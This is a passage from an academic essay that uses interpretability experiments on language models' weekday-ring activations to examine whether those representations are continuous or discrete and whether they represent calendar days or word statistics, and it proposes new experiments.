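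The time reading predicts this shift, but the plots don't show whether the model uses it or whether words unrelated to time would also move the points.

### Uncertainty as a position in space

Networks that represent probabilities as positions support the uncertainty reading. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a process with hidden states that produces a sequence of symbols. One example repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence doesn't know which step comes next, but can work out the probability of each step from the digits seen so far.

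| Digits seen | Next step is 0 | Next step is 1 | Next step is random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row follows from the one above by

new belief = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT).

η is the row of current probabilities, and T gives the probability that the process, starting from each state, produces the observed digit and moves to each other state. The three probabilities in a row add up to 1, so we can plot each row as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The observer starts at the centre and, after seeing 1 and 0, is halfway along one side. That halfway point means exactly that the next step is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

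Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a different three-state process, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent all the activations to the centre. For another process, with 36 possible beliefs, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between predictions of the next symbol (0.31). The networks' activations therefore encoded more than the next-symbol prediction.

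If a language model represented uncertainty about the day in this way, a mixture of two days would lie on the straight line between their points. An even chance of Monday or Tuesday would be at 25.7 degrees, slightly inside the ring at 0.90 from the centre. Even mixtures of days further apart would be further inside the ring. An even chance of Monday or Wednesday would be 0.62 from the centre, in the direction of Tuesday. The plane of the ring also couldn't distinguish every mixture, because it has only two dimensions and probabilities for seven days require six independent numbers.

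Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.2, a language model trained on ordinary text (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026). They gave it lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution, and its activations for different means lay along a smooth curve. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, its predictions quickly shifted to the new mean but became more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

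Intermediate points on this curve have intermediate meanings. Halfway along the curve from 300 to 700, the model predicted numbers around 500 with roughly the right spread, while a straight path between the averages made the spread too large. Sarfati and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise means 50 apart, and could estimate its direction for 350 from its directions for neighbouring means. They point out that this wouldn't normally work with a classifier for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, because those categories don't form a continuum. It isn't obvious in advance whether weekdays are more like the means or the animals.

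### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues tested the weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated some of the tests in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They first tested how much later activations change when they moved a weekday's activation slightly. The idea comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024). In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, they gradually changed the activation for one prompt into the activation for another. When the prompts were very different, the output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. Untrained models showed no such jumps, and the jumps became sharper with more training. Real activations seem to lie in the stable regions, where small moves hardly change the output, so high sensitivity may be a sign that an activation is unnatural.

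Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation for "Monday" at layer 2 and measured the effect at the full stop at layer 28. Equal steps around the ring had little effect near the seven days and a large effect between them. The researchers also calculated the Jacobian, which gives the change in each coordinate at layer 28 per unit of change in each coordinate at layer 2. The square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures sensitivity across all directions, had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inside and outside the ring like spokes.

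The next table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The pattern is strong along the ring but much weaker overall, and in GPT-2 XL it almost disappears in other directions. If unnatural activations are sensitive to changes of every kind, the relevant figures are the overall ones, which give only modest evidence that the points between days are unnatural. The figures along the ring mainly show that later layers sort positions into days. The stepping network from the earlier examples would do the same when it picks the nearest day, even if its ring tracked time to the minute. But on Shea's account, a point's content depends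 partly on how later layers treat it, so the sorting matters whether or not the activations are natural.

The names of the days might also produce the steps, since the model has seven to choose from. Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday names from the output and repeated the measurement. The changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained, so the names explain only part of the pattern.

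Low sensitivity is an imperfect sign that an activation is natural, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the connection, because artificial activations built from SAE directions lacked the stable regions that surround real ones. But nobody knows exactly what causes these regions, or whether every natural activation lies in one.

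### The hour is somewhere else

The clock-time test addresses the time reading more directly. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and compared the activations for each weekday at 22 different hours. If the ring represented time evenly, with noon at the centre of each day, an hour close to midnight should move the activation by nearly 26 degrees. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts matched the direction Engels and colleagues had found, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size.

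The model does represent the hour, in a direction almost perpendicular to the ring, with 99.8 per cent of the variation among the averages for different hours lying outside the ring's plane.

To find out which direction the model uses, the researchers gave it unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the direction that separates late from early made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier, depending on which way it moved.

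These results count strongly against the idea that points between Monday and Tuesday represent times of day. The larger effect off the ring shows that the test could detect a change in the hour, so a lack of sensitivity doesn't explain the tiny effect along the ring. The shifts that Engels and colleagues found are real, but the model doesn't seem to use them to work out the time.

### Uncertainty along the spokes

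Gupta and colleagues tested the uncertainty reading with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied how strongly the wording favoured each day and examined the layer 28 activation at the final full stop. As the two days became more equal, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed near one day's spoke. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke and moved outwards again.

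For an even split between Monday and Wednesday, the activations formed one group near Monday's spoke and another near Wednesday's. The researchers found the same pattern with five other kinds of wording, including percentages and odds. A straight-line mixture, which the triangle of beliefs would suggest, should instead lie in the direction of Tuesday.

The test is least informative about the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, because neighbouring spokes are so close that the two groups didn't separate cleanly. The clearest results come from days two or three apart. The sentences also *describe* uncertainty, which doesn't necessarily make the model uncertain, just as someone can understand "fifty per cent Monday, fifty per cent Tuesday" without any doubt about what it says. The networks of Shai and colleagues, by contrast, were uncertain about the process that produced their input.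 A closer test would use a story whose clues gradually reveal the day, and look for intermediate activations before the day's name appears.

### Seven clusters in ordinary text

The researchers also looked for what else might occupy the arcs. They analysed the activations for 32,799 web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a weekday. At first, the arcs looked well populated. Measured in units of the ring's radius, the points for each day were typically 0.65 from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart.

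Most of this scatter arose because the preceding text shifted the whole ring. For each excerpt, Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average activation across all seven versions. This removes any shift that all seven days share, but it would leave a rotation of the ring intact, because a rotation moves each day in a different direction. The subtraction reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius, and the points formed seven clusters.

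This is good evidence that naming a day puts the activation near that day's point, whatever text comes before the name. But every excerpt ended with the name of a weekday, so a text that never names the day, such as a sentence about the last minutes of the weekend, might still produce an intermediate activation.

### Why late steering looks smooth

Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, close to the output, while Gupta and colleagues steered mainly at layer 2. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) explain why this matters in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*. In GPT-2 Large, they found that the flat stretches became flatter and the jumps sharper as more layers separated the change from the measurement. The effect disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant, but mostly survived when they held the attention outputs constant.

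Small effects can build up across layers. For example, let t be a position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and suppose each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³, which moves it slightly towards the nearer day.

| Starting position | After one layer | After three layers | After six layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

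After one layer, the position still changes smoothly, but after six layers nearly every starting position has become Monday or Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found both behaviours with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 changed the output in steps, while steering the answer at layer 28 changed it smoothly.

Steering in late layers doesn't establish that the model represents the week continuously. Near the output, a point between two days can make the model give some probability to both days' names. That is a kind of uncertainty about the next word, but the model's earlier representation of the day might still have only seven states.

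### Seven states and their order

Discrete states support the labeller's view, because they leave nothing between the days to describe. Movement along a spoke can count as a change in how strongly a label applies. The results also help to settle how precisely each point represents a time. In the early layers, activations at 51.4 and 60 degrees would both represent Tuesday, rather than times four hours apart, because later layers treat them in nearly the same way. The region between two days where the later layers' response changes steeply provides a rough boundary for the content, which the number sense seems to lack.

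A structural theory can accept all this, since a structural correspondence doesn't need to be continuous. Seven points can mirror the order of seven days, and a network that counted through them would use that order. Gupta and colleagues tested the gaps between the days. They don't claim that the circular arrangement is meaningless, and their tests leave open whether anything in the model uses the order.

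The theory does lose one attraction of a map, though. On an ordinary map, a point between two towns represents a place between them, even if the mapmaker never labelled it. Points between days on the weekday ring have no comparable content. The theory's defenders have to rely on the order of the days alone, and the best evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 8B does weekday arithmetic by adding numbers instead.

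### A better test with colour

Weekdays are a hard place to look for continuity because there are only seven of them, each with its own name. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing a continuous concept such as colour. But the way we write values can produce steps even in a graded concept. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that six models represented numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 as further apart than their logarithms would predict. The models showed no such jump around 15 or between cold and hot temperatures, so the extra digit seems to matter more than any boundary in the quantity.

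Colour words have the same drawback, and models trained only on text may not represent colours as people see them. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found only a weak match between such models' colour representations and human colour perception. The match was strongest in the middle layers and collapsed at the output.

Models that also process images would be a better choice. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found that such models represent similar hues close together, and hues with the same name closer still. They could make a model describe a red rose as blue by replacing one colour's direction with another's. This shows that colour representations affect what the model says, but replacing red with blue doesn't test the shades between them.

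A useful experiment would show the model patches of colour in small steps of hue, fit a curve to the activations for every second hue, and check whether the others fall between their neighbours. The researcher could then steer the activation for one green slighttowards a bluer green at an early layer, and ask the model which of two green patches better matches the steered one. Asking for a match is better than asking for the colour's name, which would force the answer into a few categories. If the model's choice followed the shift while both patches were still green, a point between two fitted hues would have its own content even without a name. If the choice changed only at the border with blue, the model's colours would be discrete, like its days of the week.

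## Calendar time or word statistics: which domain is represented

The weekday ring fits the days of the week and the remainders after division by seven equally well. If writers mention closer days together more often, the ring also matches how often the seven names appear together in text. Resemblance can't establish which of the three it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept that structure alone leaves such questions open, although they defend the view that language models represent the world.

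The remainders are the easiest candidate to exclude, because the names of the days put the activation on the ring, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B failed at the same arithmetic when Engels and colleagues wrote it with numbers. But the ring's link to day names doesn't show whether it represents the days or the statistics of their names, because the token "Monday" is connected to both. If the derivation by Karkada and colleagues is right, the ring comes directly from word statistics, and the calendar affects it only by affecting what people write.

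### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, with messages like those the other islander would have sent. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus doesn't understand these messages, because it can't connect "coconut" with coconuts, and that a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

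The octopus is better placed to learn about weekdays than about coconuts. It could notice that the sea gets light once between a message containing "today, Monday" and one containing "today, Tuesday", which would give it some evidence of its own about the days. A language model that learns from stored documents lacks even this evidence.

Some researchers reply to Bender and Koller that a text-only model's activations mirror the structure of the world. Williams thinks this reply is too quick. Activations for "turquoise" and "navy" may mirror relations among colours only because they mirror how people use colour words, which in turn mirrors those relations. The match with the colours would then be a side effect of the match with word use, which is the one the model relies on.

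Williams applies Shea's two conditions, which he calls causal sensitivity and success relevance, to determine whether the ring represents calendar time or word statistics. Causal sensitivity can't distinguish the two, because a layer that responds to angles on the ring does so whatever the angles represent. Success relevance could, but only once we know what the model's task is.

### Warsaw, Kraków and a missing Wednesday

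We can describe a language model's task as giving correct answers or as predicting the most likely next token. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people know at first. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

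A weekday version requires a change in the week itself. Suppose a country abolishes Wednesday, so that Thursday follows Tuesday, and hardly anyone knows for the first few weeks. An existing model would output "Wednesday" if asked which day follows Tuesday there, and most people would say the same. That answer is false, but it is still the most likely one in text. The ring now has one point too many if it represents that country's week, but it is as accurate as before if it represents how people use the names.

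The model's activations and answers are the same on both interpretations, and only our judgement of them differs. The example therefore shows what the disagreement is about, but the answers alone can't settle it.

### What training rewarded

Williams proposes that a system's history determines its task. Following Shea, he counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped stabilise the behaviour that produces them, through natural selection, an individual's survival, or learning from feedback. For a language model, the relevant history is its training.

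In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to the difference between the prediction and the actual token, whether or not the text is true. If a training text contains the sentence "The day after Tuesday is Friday", the algorithm makes "Friday" more likely in that context, just as it would a correct answer. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text.

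Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers by standards such as helpfulness and honesty, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the model's further training. A rater would mark down "Friday" because it is false. On Williams's account, a model trained this way can acquire the task of giving true answers, because the truth of its answers helped shape its behaviour.

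These verdicts apply to the whole model and don't determine what the ring represents. A pretrained model could represent the facts as a step towards predicting text. In Williams's example, a model that has to imitate someone who knows little geography might start from the actual capital and then move away from it. Conversely, a model trained on feedback might give true answers from word statistics that happen to match the facts. Williams thinks only that RLHF gives an additional reason to expect structures whose function is to match the world.

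The Kraków example also shows a weakness in the argument about feedback. Raters who hadn't heard about the move would reward "Warsaw", so the feedback rewards what raters believe, which usually but not always matches the truth. Feedback therefore leaves it unclear whether the model represents what is true or what raters think is true, just as it was unclear whether the frog represents flies or small dark moving things. Scoring answers about dates with a calendar program would remove the influence of raters' beliefs.

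It is also unclear what RLHF does to a ring that already exists. If a model forms its ring in pretraining and RLHF leaves it unchanged, the same ring would represent word statistics in the original model and could represent days in the chatbot made from it. Williams could reply that natural selection also preserves traits that are already useful, so feedback can give a structure a new function by keeping it. Supporting that reply would require showing that feedback would have changed the ring if the ring had led to false answers about days.

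Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the link between representation and success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round and gets lost still has a map of Toronto. Yetman's alternative, which fits this intuition, requires that a state carry exploitable information about something, that exploiting this information enable robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state play a role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. But a ring could meet all these conditions for both the days and the use of their names, and Yetman leaves open whether models represent the world or only text. If representation doesn't depend on success, we can't use Williams's way of choosing between the days and the use of their names.

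### Reference through other people

Externalists about meaning answer the octopus example differently. On Saul Kripke's theory, a name refers to a thing because a chain of uses leads back to an occasion when someone gave the thing that name. A speaker in the chain can know very little about the thing. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a language model's words could refer in this way, provided the model counts as part of the linguistic community.

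Kripke's account also requires speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and it isn't clear that a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner report two replies. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention because it ensures that the model continues past usage. Pepp drops the requirement on the grounds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

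Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that existing externalist theories depend too much on features of human speakers, and propose a version suited to AI. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. They start from the idea that the number is a credit score because of its causal history. The program's initial design doesn't make it one, since with different training data the same program could have ended up assessing people's political affiliation. When Lucie asks about 13,483, the output of a neuron in the middle of the network, the bank tells her that it means nothing by itself.

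The weekday ring is in the same position as that neuron. If externalists are right, "Tuesday" in a model's output refers to Tuesday, but they need a further argument to show that the activation at 51.4 degrees does too. The natural one is that the activation inherits its reference from the word that produces it. The activation would then represent a day, but it would do so even if the seven points lay in random order. An externalist can therefore say which domain the ring represents without giving its shape any role.

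Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, add a requirement about function to the chain. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in such a chain. The chain supplies information about the world, but a state can be right or wrong only if it also has a history that gives it a function. Like Williams, they think RLHF provides that function, because raters judge answers by standards such as truthfulness.

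They also argue that a prompt can supply a temporary function. If a prompt lists several dates with their weekdays and then gives a new date, success depends on the actual calendar, even for a model that has had only pretraining. This is a weaker case than RLHF because the model's weights don't change and the function disappears when the prompt ends.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that structure might be enough for words such as "and", whose meaning consists in their logical relations. It isn't enough for weekdays, even if there is little more to Tuesday than its place between Monday and Wednesday. Rotating the week leaves the relations between its days unchanged, so structure alone doesn't determine which day is Tuesday.

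In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that every account of grounding is another description in language, and that language can't produce grounding. But an account of grounding only has to describe correctly what connects a state to the world, not create that connection.

### The case for linguistic content only

Other philosophers think the evidence supports only content about language. According to Millière and Buckner, Titus argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does, and Butlin doubts that next-token prediction can give internal states a function that involves the world.

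Shea requires explanations of success to be direct. This requirement strengthens the case that pretrained models represent word statistics rather than calendar time, because the calendar helps to explain such a model's predictions only through its connection with text.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word. Scientists work out hidden causes from the patterns they observe, and a capable model might do the same with the processes that generate its text. Millière and Buckner also warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Both replies show that content about days is possible, but not that the weekday ring has it. In the published version of his paper, Williams says that a case for real-world content has to rule out the more deflationary candidates.

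### What the experiments so far can separate

The experiments on weekday and month circles don't settle whether the circles represent calendar time or word statistics. When Engels and colleagues changed the starting day encoded on the circle, the correct answer was also the most likely next word. The same is true of the questions Wurgaft and colleagues used. Gupta and colleagues found strong evidence against the circle representing continuous time, but seven separate states could represent either seven days or seven words.

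The experiments of Feucht and colleagues do a little more to distinguish calendar time from word statistics. When Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August", it computes the sum 14. Nothing in the pattern of co-occurrence among the twelve month names corresponds to 14, so the activation can't represent that pattern at that stage. But the sum could still match the statistics of numbers in text.

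Williams proposes changing a model's geometry so that it matches one domain better and the other worse, then comparing the effects on success. For capitals, the facts and the word statistics differ because people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Chen and colleagues came close to this test. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Pushing the activations away from a city's correct position made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them towards it helped only slightly. Williams points out that these models had no RLHF, so the researchers should have measured success by the probability of the text and not by the truth of the answers. They also didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations match word statistics.

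To apply the test to weekdays, suppose that calendar time corresponds to an even ring and word statistics to an uneven ring with the weekend set apart. A researcher could take a slightly irregular ring and move its points towards either arrangement. The researcher would then measure success by the probability a pretrained model gives to real text, or by the truth of the answers from a model trained on feedback.

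The results might still be hard to interpret. If neither change had any effect, the model probably doesn't use the spacing at all, as the evidence that Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers would suggest. If the uneven ring worked better, the reason might be that people live differently at weekends, which is a fact about the world as well as about text.

The term "word statistics" can also be too broad to contrast with calendar time. If it covers every regularity in text, it includes people's tendency to answer questions about days correctly. Matching the calendar can then improve a model's predictions only by improving its match with those statistics. To separate the two, the test needs text that regularly names a day other than the actual one.

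### Diarists who have lost count

One could create such text by simulating a town that holds a market every Thursday and rings its church bells every Sunday. Some inhabitants keep accurate diaries. Others missed a day in their count while at sea, so they always write the name of the previous day.

| Actual day | Event | Accurate diarist | Diarist one day behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday | Market | "Thursday" | "Wednesday" |
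| Sunday | Bells | "Sunday" | "Saturday" |

A small network trained to predict the diaries could choose the right word in two ways. It could work out the actual day from the event and then go back one day for some diarists, or it could learn which word goes with each event for each diarist. Market entries by both kinds of diarist should produce the same point on a ring in the network's middle layers if the ring represents the actual day, and neighbouring points if it represents the next word.

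To check how the network uses the ring, a researcher could then take an entry about the market and move the activation to the point for Friday. If that point represents the actual day, the accurate diarist's entry should continue with "Friday" and the other diarist's with "Thursday". If it represents the next word, both should continue with "Friday".

A sceptic could say that the point represents the word an accurate diarist would use. To test this, the researcher could train another network only on diaries by people who are one, two or three days behind. If market entries by all of them still produced one point, it couldn't stand for an accurate diarist's word, because the text would contain no accurate diarists. It might still stand for the event, so the diaries should also include entries that give the day in other ways, such as "four days after the bells". Shai and colleagues' networks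 tracked the hidden states of the process that generated their input, which suggests that a network could learn this.

Success would show that training on text alone can produce states that track the days rather than the words for them, but not that the ring in Llama 3.1 8B does so. To test the ring, one could give the model stories in which the reader can work out the day but a character is wrong about it, then change the activation that carries the day and see whether the character's mistaken answer also shifts.

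### What the label "Monday" leaves open

Researchers usually label a direction "Monday" because the passages that activate it most contain that word. Readers then take the label to mean the day, because that is what the word means in the researcher's language. But the passages are equally good evidence that the direction represents the word itself, and the label hides this ambiguity.

Informational semantics, the theory behind this way of labelling, favours the view that the direction represents the word rather than the day. As Williams points out, people constantly write about things that are absent, past, future or imaginary. The token "Monday" is excellent evidence that the word is present but poor evidence that the text was written on a Monday. To claim that the direction represents the day, a labeller must also appeal to the chain of testimony or to a function, as a defender of the ring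 must.

Labels can still distinguish some of the possibilities, because each label predicts different responses. A direction for the English word "Monday" should respond to the band name Happy Mondays but not to the French word "lundi", while a direction for the day should do the opposite. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. If the model's weekday features behave this way, they don't represent the words of a single language, though they could still represent what the use of all these words has in common.

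The diaries would give a labeller better evidence. A direction for the actual Thursday would be active both in entries that call the day "Thursday" and in entries that call it "Wednesday". A labeller who looked only at the names might decide that the direction had no single meaning, but one who noticed that the town held its market on all those days could correctly label it "Thursday, whatever the diarist calls it".
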